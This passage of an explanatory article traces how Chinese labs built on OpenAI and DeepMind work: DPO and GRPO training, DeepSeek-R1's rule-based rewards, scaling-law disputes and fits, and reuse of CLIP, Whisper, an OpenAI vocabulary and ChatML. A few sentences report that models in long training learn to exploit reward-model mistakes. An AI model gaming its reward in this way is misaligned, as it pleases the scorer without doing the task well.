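π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

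r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when InstructGPT's loss subtracts one answer's reward from another's. What remains is a loss that contains only the probabilities of the two answers:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)])

A lab can minimise the DPO loss directly on its stored comparisons, without a critic, a separate reward model or new answers from the model during training. DPO still depends heavily on OpenAI's work, because its formula combines the reward-model loss and the drift penalty that OpenAI used.

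Baichuan was already using DPO four months later, at the start of its safety training, to fix specific weaknesses with a small amount of data. DeepSeek used it for its first general chat model. DPO raised that model's score from 6.43 to 6.69 on AlignBench, a set of Chinese questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of 10. Zhipu tried both DPO and PPO on ChatGLM-32B, which scored 6.37 after fine-tuning alone, 6.68 with DPO and 6.75 with PPO. DPO also made the answers about a third longer, and PPO about a quarter. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so some of the improvement may not be real.

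### GRPO removes the critic

DeepSeek simplified PPO in a different way. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each one with the rest of the group. An answer with reward r_i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

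DeepSeek replaced PPO's critic with the group average, which saves a lot of memory. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that a critic is usually as large as the model being trained, so for DeepSeek-V3 it would have added 671 billion weights. The rest of GRPO comes from OpenAI's version of RLHF. It keeps PPO's limit on the size of each change and the penalty for drifting from a reference model, though the penalty is a separate term in the formula instead of a deduction from the reward.

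One drawback of GRPO is that it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including the correct first steps of a solution that goes wrong later, whereas a critic can judge each token separately. GRPO also tends to need many more answers per question, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Generating answers is slow, and took up more than 80% of the training time in Zhipu's PPO runs.

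### Answers a program can check

GRPO works with any kind of reward. DeepSeek used it with a preference-based reward model for V3, but became famous for using it without one. In January 2025 it released R1-Zero, which it had trained from the V3 base model using only reinforcement learning. Simple programs computed the reward by comparing final answers to mathematics problems with known solutions, running code against test cases, and checking that the model had put its reasoning between the right markers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

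DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the two kinds of human data used for InstructGPT: example answers to imitate and rankings of answers. Zheng and colleagues had tried to skip fine-tuning on example answers in 2023, and their model's command of language had collapsed. DeepSeek started with a far stronger base model and a reward that was much harder to cheat, and either difference could explain why R1-Zero succeeded. DeepSeek says it avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because a model in a long training run learns to exploit their mistakes.

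But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek restored much of the training it had left out of R1-Zero. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again, and ran reinforcement learning a second time with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Part of the process | InstructGPT, 2022 | Baichuan 2, 2023 | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 |
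|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers before reinforcement learning | About 13,000 prompts | More than 100,000 examples | Thousands, with more between the two rounds |
| Source of the reward | Reward model | Reward model | Programs for mathematics, code and logic; reward models for other requests |
| Judge of which answer is more helpful | Contractors | Human annotators | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO, with some DPO for safety | GRPO |
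| Critic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reference for the drift penalty | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model | A recent copy of the model, replaced every 400 steps |

The largest change from InstructGPT in R1's helpfulness training is that an AI model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers instead of people. Anthropic had published the idea of replacing human judgments with AI ones in 2022. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled because an answer's position tends to bias a model's judgment. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained the reward model on those. The reward model still learned from pairs of answers, as InstructGPT's did.

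DeepSeek also let the model move further during training. In the first round, it set β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, to 0.001. It also kept replacing the reference model, so the penalty slowed R1's drift without keeping it close to its starting point. Baichuan had let PPO raise a token's probability by 10% before the limit applied. DeepSeek let it rise elevenfold, because a tighter limit cut off the training signal for too many tokens.

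DeepSeek used human-style preferences in only a small part of R1's reinforcement learning, the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps. It found that the model might start to exploit the reward model if this training continued for longer. InstructGPT's basic sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning has lasted longer. Alibaba still used it in 2026 to train the test models when it compared designs for Qwen3.8.

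## How did Chinese labs use the OpenAI and DeepMind scaling laws?

A lab can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it must choose the model's size, the amount of text and the training settings in advance. Scaling laws let it base those choices on experiments with small models. OpenAI published the best-known early laws in 2020, and DeepMind corrected them in 2022. Chinese labs adopted both labs' methods, but by 2024 several were running their own measurements and often getting very different numbers.

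### OpenAI's laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell very regularly as they scaled up. For a model with plenty of text and N weights, not counting its vocabulary tables, it was about

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. Similar formulas hold for the amount of text (exponent 0.095) and for compute (exponent 0.050). Kaplan and colleagues warn that the large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning, so a lab with a different tokenizer has to remeasure them.

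The same paper explains the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND. A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to process a token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six.

OpenAI's most influential result was its advice on how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. The best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27. A lab with ten times the compute should therefore make its model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

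Two Chinese labs later used another formula from the paper, for the batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between weight updates. Larger batches keep more chips busy at once, but beyond a critical size they waste compute. OpenAI found that this size depends almost entirely on the loss L and is about 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.8 tokens.

These power laws have an obvious flaw, which is that they predict a loss of zero for a large enough model. Nobody can predict every next word of a text, so the real loss must level off somewhere. Nine months later, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, a paper from much the same OpenAI group, some of whom went on to found Anthropic, added a constant:

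L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x can be the model size, the compute or the amount of data. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the data, and the other term is the loss that scaling can remove. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the fitted L∞ was 3.12, and by the formula a model with a billion weights has a loss only 0.02 higher.

The group showed that this form worked for images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems. Its fit for ordinary text still had no constant, because even GPT-3's results were not enough to estimate one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted another family of language models and found that leaving out the constant changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

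### DeepMind's correction

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022) argued that the big models of the day had far too many weights for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind had trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights.

In one set of experiments, it fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. A small model could see a lot of text for the same compute and a large one only a little. The loss was high at both extremes, and the bottom of a parabola through the results gave the best size. In another set, DeepMind trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. It also fitted a formula to all the final losses:

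L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for having finite text. The best split of a compute budget C is the point where 1% more weights would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more text. All the methods gave roughly the same result, that model size and the amount of text should both grow about as C^0.5. DeepMind recommended 205 billion tokens for 10 billion weights and 1.5 trillion tokens for 67 billion weights. This became the rule of about 20 tokens per weight ("tokens per parameter" in most papers).

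To test its scaling law, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and cost much less to run.

### Why the two labs disagreed

DeepMind partly blamed the learning rate, which labs usually lower gradually over a training run. OpenAI had used one long schedule for all its models. When it measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high, so the model looked worse than one whose schedule ended at that point.

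*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by recreating OpenAI's set-up and changing it step by step. The exponents below show how fast the best model size grows with compute on one of the paper's two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's original method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
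| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the batch size and optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

The last layer turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for much of the computation in small models, so ignoring it distorts the comparison between small and large ones. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted for 1.6 billion tokens in OpenAI's runs. To finish it, small models had to be trained on more text than they needed. This made the amount of text needed appear to grow slowly with compute.

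Matching the learning-rate schedule made little difference, so DeepMind's advice was right but its explanation for the disagreement with OpenAI was mostly wrong. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also found that the schedule mattered little. They attributed most of the disagreement to OpenAI leaving the vocabulary tables out of its model sizes, combined with its use of very small models. When they applied OpenAI's way of counting to DeepMind's formula over the same range of sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's published 0.73.

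DeepMind had made mistakes of its own. Its fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per weight for a model like Chinchilla, although its other methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the paper and fitted the formula again. They got

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

which gives about 20 tokens per weight. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed the cause: the fitting software had stopped too early because of the way it averaged errors. This also explained the paper's implausible precision. To justify so narrow a margin of error, DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 training runs.

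The 20-to-1 rule has held up since then. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepMind's stated model sizes differ by up to 15% from the sizes its stated dimensions imply, but that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays near 20 whichever sizes are used.

### Yi-34B and the cost of serving

01.AI trained Yi-34B on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. With the number of weights rounded to 34 billion, the training compute was

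6 × (34 × 10⁹) × (3.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ operations

A model with 34 billion weights needs 680 billion tokens under the 20-to-1 rule. *Yi* gives the optimum as "around 1T" (one trillion). That difference is well within the uncertainty in Chinchilla's formula, which gives 1.9 trillion tokens as DeepMind fitted it and 650 billion in the corrected version. 01.AI used far more tokens than the optimum by any of these estimates.

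But when the rule is applied to a fixed compute budget of 6.3 × 10²³ operations instead of a fixed model size, it recommends about 73 billion weights and 1.45 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's figures. With a budget the size of Chinchilla's, 01.AI trained a model with half as many weights on twice as much text. The losses below come from the corrected formula, which describes DeepMind's data and tokenizer, so only the differences between the rows are meaningful for Yi.

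| Plan | Weights | Tokens | Training operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi's size, 20 tokens per weight | 34 billion | 680 billion | 1.4 × 10²³ | 2.020 |
| Yi's budget, 20 tokens per weight | 73 billion | 1.45 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1.972 |
| What 01.AI did | 34 billion | 3.1 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1.978 |

By this estimate, halving the model's size raised 01.AI's loss by only about 0.3%. It also more than halved the compute needed for each token, because a model uses about two operations per weight to produce one. Yi-34B needs 68 billion operations per token, while a 73-billion-weight model would need 146 billion. Chinchilla's rule leaves out this saving because it minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, regardless of how many people will use the model afterwards.

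01.AI also wanted the model to run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to four bits per weight, 34 billion weights take up 17 gigabytes and 73 billion take up over 36. This memory limit influenced Yi's size more than any scaling law did. 01.AI used Chinchilla as a reference point, taking 70 billion weights as the conventional size, then chose a smaller model and trained it on more text to compensate. Meta had also trained Llama 2 well past Chinchilla's optimum.

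### Baichuan 2's forecast

Chinese papers often cite scaling laws without using them. For example, in the introduction to a 2024 paper, Tsinghua researchers credit OpenAI's law with starting the pursuit of ever larger models, but this is historical background and didn't affect any training decision. A number in a lab's plans that was derived from a scaling law is better evidence of use.

Baichuan used one to forecast how well its models would do. Yang and colleagues trained small models with 10 million to 3 billion weights, each on up to 1 trillion tokens of the data they had prepared for Baichuan 2. They then fitted OpenAI's formula with the constant,

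L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

and used it to predict the losses of the 7-billion and 13-billion models after 2.6 trillion tokens. They report that the predictions were very accurate, though they show this only as two stars on a chart.

The largest test model took about 1.8 × 10²² operations to train and the 13-billion-parameter model about 2 × 10²³, so Baichuan was extrapolating to roughly eleven times as much compute. But the test models were all trained on about the same amount of text, so their compute differed mainly because of their size. The forecast also had to hold for 2.6 times as much text as any of them had been trained on, and the formula has no separate term for the amount of text.

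A company can use a forecast like this to estimate what its money will buy before it starts a long training run. The forecast can't show how to divide the compute between model size and training data, because its only input is total compute, C. Baichuan evidently did not follow DeepMind on that division, since it trained its 13-billion-weight model on 200 tokens per weight and its 7-billion-weight model on about 370.

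### MiniCPM and Hunyuan-Large get new numbers

DeepSeek used DeepMind's fixed-budget method for its first general language model, in January 2024. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek confirmed that model size and the amount of training text should grow at similar rates, but found that the best ratio of tokens to weights depends on the data and is lower for better text. If so, DeepMind's figure of 20 tokens per weight is specific to its data and methods, and other labs should expect a different one.

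Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), who cited OpenAI in the introduction to their Tsinghua paper *MiniCPM*, also measured their own ratio of training text to model size. They first reduced the computation the experiments needed. DeepMind had shown that a model does best when the learning-rate schedule matches the length of the run, so testing six model sizes on six amounts of text would normally take 36 separate runs. Hu and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant for most of a run and lowered it only over roughly the last tenth. They could then save copies of a model along one long run and finish each copy with a short decay, so they needed only six long runs and some short additions.

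They fitted DeepMind's formula to the results and found, as DeepMind had, that model size and training text should grow at nearly the same rate. But their best ratio was 192 tokens per weight on average, almost ten times Chinchilla's. This number is shaky because they trained their test models on only 10 to 60 tokens per weight and extrapolated from there with the formula. Their rough estimate from Meta's published training curves for Llama 2 works out to about 70 to 100 tokens per weight.

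The group also copied OpenAI's method for choosing the batch size but measured new constants, which gave a batch size of 1.21 × 10⁹ / L^6.24 tokens, where L is the loss. At a loss of 2.5, this is about 4 million tokens, while OpenAI's constants give about 2.5 million. The group trained MiniCPM-2.4B with batches of 3.93 million tokens.

Tencent provides the clearest case of a Chinese lab planning a large model with these laws. *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) describes a mixture of experts with 389 billion weights, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. Tencent started with the compute formula. The factor of 6 in C ≈ 6ND was too low for a mixture of experts reading long texts, so it worked out a new one, with N as the number of active weights:

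C ≈ 9.59ND + 2.3 × 10⁸ D

It then trained models with 10 million to 1 billion active weights on up to 100 billion tokens. OpenAI's critical batch size let it correct for wasted compute: a run at exactly the critical size uses twice the minimum. DeepMind's fixed-budget curves gave the best size for each budget, and a power law through those points gave

N_opt = 0.0059 × C^0.53

For Tencent's computing budget, the optimum was 58.1 billion active weights and 5.6 trillion tokens. Tencent chose 52 billion and about 7 trillion, reasoning that the curve is so flat near its lowest point that a slightly smaller model would perform almost as well. The curve in the Yi calculation is flat in the same way.

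Tencent's exponent of 0.53 is close to DeepMind's 0.50, which confirms that model size and training text should grow together. Tencent's optimal ratio is again much higher than DeepMind's, at 96 tokens per active weight. But the finished model was trained on only 18 tokens per weight if all 389 billion weights are counted. Chinchilla's rule was for models that use every weight on every token, and doesn't establish which count to use for a mixture of experts.

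Tencent also extrapolated very far from its test runs. The largest possible one, with a billion active weights and 100 billion tokens, would have used less than a three-thousandth of the planned compute. Over that range, a small error in the exponent greatly changes the recommended size. The finished model did well in Tencent's tests, but nobody trained other sizes at full scale, so we can't know whether 58 billion was the optimum.

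### New laws for learning rates and experts

OpenAI's 2020 rule sets the learning rate at 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × ln N, where N is the number of weights. It is less useful today than OpenAI's other formulas because it falls to zero at about 12 billion weights and so gives no usable value for modern large models.

Chinese labs have done much of the work on new ways to choose training settings. In January 2024, DeepSeek published its own formulas for setting the learning rate and batch size from the compute budget. Porian and colleagues took their approach to these settings from DeepSeek and got broadly similar results, so DeepSeek's method helped explain why the OpenAI and DeepMind scaling laws disagreed.

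The Shanghai company StepFun made a much larger attempt. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. They found that the best learning rate depends on both the model size and the amount of text, while the best batch size depends mainly on the text:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

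For a model with a billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, this "Step Law" gives a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. OpenAI's rule gives a learning rate of 0.00035, less than a quarter as high. StepFun trained 120 models of that size with different settings to find the lowest loss. The Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the lowest, compared with 0.95% for OpenAI's rule and 0.93% for DeepSeek's. By OpenAI's own compute law, a lab would need about 20% more compute to make up 0.95%.

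The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older rules because StepFun always lowered the learning rate to the same very small value at the end of a run, while most earlier labs stopped at a tenth of the maximum. By StepFun's own account, stopping at a tenth makes lower starting rates look better. StepFun fitted the Step Law to models with 60 million weights or more, and *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) found that it recommends learning rates about four times too high for models with 250,000 to 2 million weights.

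Mixture-of-experts models need further rules, because a lab has to decide how many experts to build and how many to use for each token. Tencent also set different learning rates for the experts in Hunyuan-Large. Each of the 16 specialised experts processes only about a sixteenth of the tokens in a batch, while the shared expert processes them all. Because the specialised experts have a smaller effective batch, Tencent cut their learning rate to about 0.31 of the shared expert's. Its formula uses a quantity from OpenAI's 2020 paper, the batch size above which training faster takes too much extra data.

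Moonshot studied sparsity, which is higher when a model uses a smaller share of its experts for each token. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) credits Moonshot's Kimi team with showing that greater sparsity can directly lower the loss. That would favour models with many experts, but the same paper found that reasoning scores do not keep improving as sparsity rises. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, and a model can get better at that without getting better at mathematics.

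Labs outside China have begun to use Chinese scaling laws to plan their models. In 2025, Tian and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group published one such law. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) summarises it as relating compute to the share of experts a model uses and to how finely the lab divides them. SK Telecom in South Korea used the law to design a model with 688 billion weights, 33 billion of them active. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company put serving speed ahead of the training optimum, as 01.AI had done with Yi.

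## Which OpenAI releases went into Chinese image, speech and text models?

Chinese labs learned RLHF and scaling laws from OpenAI's papers, and they also used several of the models it released. OpenAI's weights mattered most in speech, where Alibaba and Moonshot built audio models on its speech recogniser, Whisper. Alibaba built on the weights of OpenAI's CLIP for images in 2022, but later Chinese image models mostly combined OpenAI's method with weights from other suppliers. Early Chinese text generators used GPT-2's design but not its weights. Chinese labs also adopted a vocabulary and a chat format from OpenAI. At least one has trained a model starting from gpt-oss, the language models OpenAI released in August 2025.

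### GPT-2 and the first Chinese text generators

GPT-2 is a Transformer that predicts the next token. Its largest version has 1.5 billion weights. In February 2019 OpenAI published the paper, the code for running the model and the weights of the smallest version. It released the larger versions in stages until November, but did not release the training code.

GPT-2's weights were of little use for Chinese because nearly all the training text was English, so Chinese developers trained their own. Two projects from 2019 did this with code from people who had rebuilt GPT-2, not directly from OpenAI. GPT2-Chinese, a popular program that let hobbyists train generators of poems and novels, used Hugging Face's rewritten version of GPT-2's code and the Chinese vocabulary from Google's BERT. The other project, gpt2-ml, trained a Chinese model with 1.5 billion weights using code adapted from Grover,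 an American academic project that followed GPT-2's design.

Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence made a larger model, CPM, in late 2020. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020) wrote in *CPM* that GPT-3 was hard to use for Chinese because OpenAI had not released the weights and 93% of the training text was English. They described their design as similar to GPT-2's and trained 2.6 billion weights from scratch on 100 gigabytes of Chinese text, which took two weeks on 64 Nvidia chips. The largest CPM has the same width and number of layers and attention heads as a mid-sized GPT-3 whose dimensions OpenAI had published.

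BERT's vocabulary split Chinese words into single characters, so the team built a new one for CPM. Without any training on the task, CPM chose the correct idiom from ten options 68.5% of the time on a fill-in-the-gap test. It was poor at answering questions about a passage. On one test, it gave exactly the expected answer only 1.3% of the time because it tended to write long, repetitive sentences.

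### CLIP and Chinese CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, matches pictures with text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector. OpenAI trained them together on about 400 million captioned images from the web, so that a picture and its own caption would get similar vectors. In each training step, the software takes a batch of pairs and multiplies every image vector u with every caption vector v. The loss for image i is

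loss = −log [e^(u_i·v_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(u_i·v_j/τ)]

The sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and τ controls how much differences between the scores matter. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the batch in the same way. Suppose a photo of a panda scores 3 with its own caption, 2 with "a black and white dog" and 1 with "a bowl of noodles", after division by τ. The right caption gets a share of 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. Training raises the first score and lowers the other two.

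OpenAI released CLIP's weights and the code for running them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but did not release its training data. Alibaba used these weights directly in *Chinese CLIP* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which kept OpenAI's image encoder and replaced the English text encoder with a Chinese one in the style of BERT. The team collected about 200 million captioned images, more than half of them from a public dataset by LAION, a German nonprofit. They first froze the image encoder and trained only the text encoder to match it, then trained both so that the image encoder could learn from pictures on Chinese websites.

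Alibaba also trained a version of Chinese CLIP from random weights, and it did much worse on all three Chinese image-search tests than the version that started from OpenAI's weights. OpenAI's weights therefore helped a lot for a lab with 200 million images, though a lab with several times as many might have needed them less. OpenAI never released an image encoder as large as the one in Alibaba's biggest Chinese CLIP model, so that encoder must have come from somewhere else, probably OpenCLIP, an open remake of CLIP.

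### Joining an encoder to a language model

CLIP can compare a picture with a sentence, but it can't generate text. LLaVA, which researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft and Columbia University published in April 2023, gave developers a simple way to connect CLIP's image encoder to a chatbot. LLaVA used Vicuna, the Berkeley-led chatbot based on LLaMA.

1. The image encoder cuts the picture into squares and produces a vector for each. At a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, the encoder LLaVA used produces 256 vectors of 1,024 numbers.
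2. A small network called a projector converts each vector to the width of the language model's token vectors, which is 5,120 numbers for the larger Vicuna. LLaVA's projector was a single matrix.
3. The software inserts the converted vectors into the language model's input, next to the vectors for the user's words. The attention layers then process them all in the same way.
4. Training starts with the projector alone, on captioned images, while both large networks stay frozen. Then the projector and the language model train together on example conversations about pictures.

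GPT-4 generated LLaVA's 158,000 example conversations from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. LLaVA combined OpenAI's weights and GPT-4's outputs with weights derived from Meta's.

The same approach works for sound. *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (2023) describes a single layer that converts 1,280 numbers from Whisper into the 4,096 that LLaMA takes as input. Such a layer has about 5.2 million weights, less than 0.1% of the number in a 7-billion-weight language model. Developers can also vary which parts they freeze. *UniWhisper* (2026) connects Whisper to a small Qwen model, freezes the language model, and trains the encoder and the projector.

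Chinese labs adopted the general design quickly. 01.AI wrote in *Yi* that it had followed and improved LLaVA's practice when it added images to its chat model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL models use the same three parts but compress the encoder's output to save computation. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encoder produces 1,024 vectors for each section of an image, which the model compresses to 256 before they reach the language model.

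### Whose image encoders did Chinese labs use?

Most of the Chinese models below started from a CLIP-style encoder, but only Chinese CLIP started from OpenAI's own weights.

| Chinese model | Date | Starting weights of the image encoder | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese CLIP, except the largest | November 2022 | CLIP | OpenAI |
| Qwen-VL | August 2023 | OpenCLIP | LAION |
| Yi-VL | January 2024 | OpenCLIP | LAION |
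| DeepSeek-VL | March 2024 | SigLIP, plus SAM in the larger version | Google and Meta |
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | DFN | Apple |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | Random numbers | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | SigLIP 2 | Google |

American academics and others wrote OpenCLIP, new training code for OpenAI's CLIP method, and LAION used it to train new weights on its own public data. Alibaba probably chose an OpenCLIP image encoder for Qwen-VL because it was bigger. It has 1.9 billion weights, about six times as many as the largest Transformer image encoder OpenAI had released. OpenAI's weights still had some influence on OpenCLIP, because LAION had used CLIP to remove images that didn't match their captions from its data.

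SigLIP, Google's competitor to CLIP, uses a loss that treats every possible pairing of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question, so it doesn't need CLIP's sum over the whole batch. DeepSeek added SAM, Meta's model for outlining objects, to the larger DeepSeek-VL model to pick up fine detail that SigLIP misses at low resolution.

Alibaba trained its own image encoder for Qwen2.5-VL but went back to an American one within a year. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) says that the encoder in Qwen3-VL, which Qwen3-Omni shares, started from SigLIP 2. Alibaba evidently still found borrowed weights worthwhile, even though it could train its own. In 2026, DeepSeek instead trained the encoder for V4.1-Flash from scratch.

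### Whisper in Qwen-Audio and Kimi-Audio

OpenAI released Whisper's code and weights under the MIT licence in September 2022, but not its training data. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) reports that Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, and *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) lists model sizes from 39 million to 1.55 billion weights.

Whisper converts a recording to a spectrogram, which shows the strength of 80 frequency bands 100 times a second. Two layers at the start of the encoder reduce this to 50 vectors a second, and the remaining layers add information from the surrounding sound to each vector. A decoder then writes the transcript. To build a chatbot that accepts audio, a lab can keep the encoder and replace the decoder with a language model.

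In November 2023, Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) connected the 640-million-weight encoder of OpenAI's Whisper-large-v2 to Qwen-7B. *Qwen-Audio* halved the number of vectors from the encoder, so a 30-second clip takes up 750. It also kept Whisper's tags, which tell the decoder what language to expect and whether to transcribe or translate, and added tags for describing sounds and answering questions.

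Alibaba had only about 30,000 hours of ordinary speech-recognition data for this model, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI had used, so starting from Whisper's weights saved it from collecting much more. OpenAI trained Whisper only on speech, but the encoder also retains information about background noise, which made it a reasonable starting point for tasks such as recognising music and everyday sounds.

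Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) switched to the newer Whisper-large-v3 and, in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, compared the resulting model with Whisper. On Mandarin recordings from the public Common Voice collection, Qwen2-Audio got 6.9% of words wrong and Whisper 12.8%. But Alibaba's team acknowledge that Qwen2-Audio had trained on data of the same kind, while Whisper had not. On Fleurs, where neither model had that advantage, Qwen2-Audio's error rate in Chinese was 7.5% and Whisper's was 7.7%. Alibaba had therefore improved the transcription of Chinese very little, and its main addition was the ability to talk about the sound.

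Moonshot relied on Whisper even more heavily. According to the *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025), the model adds together two kinds of input for every 80 milliseconds of sound. One is a vector from a pretrained Whisper encoder. The other is a token from a tool that Zhipu made for its GLM-4-Voice model by adding a layer to Whisper's encoder that replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list. Moonshot also used Whisper to identify the languages in its 13 million hours of training recordings and to transcribe the English parts. It transcribed the Mandarin parts with Paraformer, a Chinese speech recogniser.

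Alibaba stopped using Whisper's weights in September 2025. Its previous Omni model, Qwen2.5-Omni, still had the encoder from Qwen2-Audio, as *OmniVinci* (2025) notes. For Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba trained a new encoder, AuT, from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, almost 30 times as much as OpenAI used for the original Whisper. AuT is about the same size as the encoder it replaced. *Whisper-AuT* calls it "Whisper-like", though AuT limits attention to short windows so that it can process live speech.

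Software transcribed most of the recordings used to train AuT. A speech recogniser can therefore contribute to a new model by supplying transcripts for the training data, even when the developer trains all the weights from scratch.

By 2026 Alibaba had doubled the amount of audio to 40 million hours, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). The report gives a rate of 6.25 vectors a second, so ten hours of sound take up 225,000 vectors, which fits within the model's limit of 256,000 tokens. At Qwen-Audio's rate, the same ten hours would take up 900,000.

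### A vocabulary and a chat format

OpenAI's free tokenizer software, tiktoken, includes cl100k_base, a vocabulary of about 100,000 entries that OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, started with this vocabulary and added common words and characters from Chinese and other languages, for a total of about 152,000 entries. Slightly less than two thirds of Qwen's vocabulary therefore comes from OpenAI, because Alibaba split numbers into single digits and did not need OpenAI's entries for longer numbers. Two years later, Qwen3-Omni still had a vocabulary of about 152,000 entries. Zhipu also built the vocabulary of its 2024 model GLM-4 on cl100k_base.

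OpenAI's vocabulary gave Alibaba a list of tokens that already worked well for English and computer code. The vocabulary contained no trained weights, so Alibaba still had to learn a vector for every token. Alibaba could also have built a full vocabulary from its own text, as 01.AI did for Yi.

ChatML, another OpenAI convention, marks who is speaking in a conversation. Each turn has a special opening token, the speaker's role (system, user or assistant), the text and a closing token. Alibaba and 01.AI both used this style for their chat data and trained their models only on the assistant's turns. 01.AI found that the data format substantially affected Yi's performance. Still, this was a minor borrowing, since any lab could have designed such a format.

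### Has a Chinese lab built on gpt-oss?

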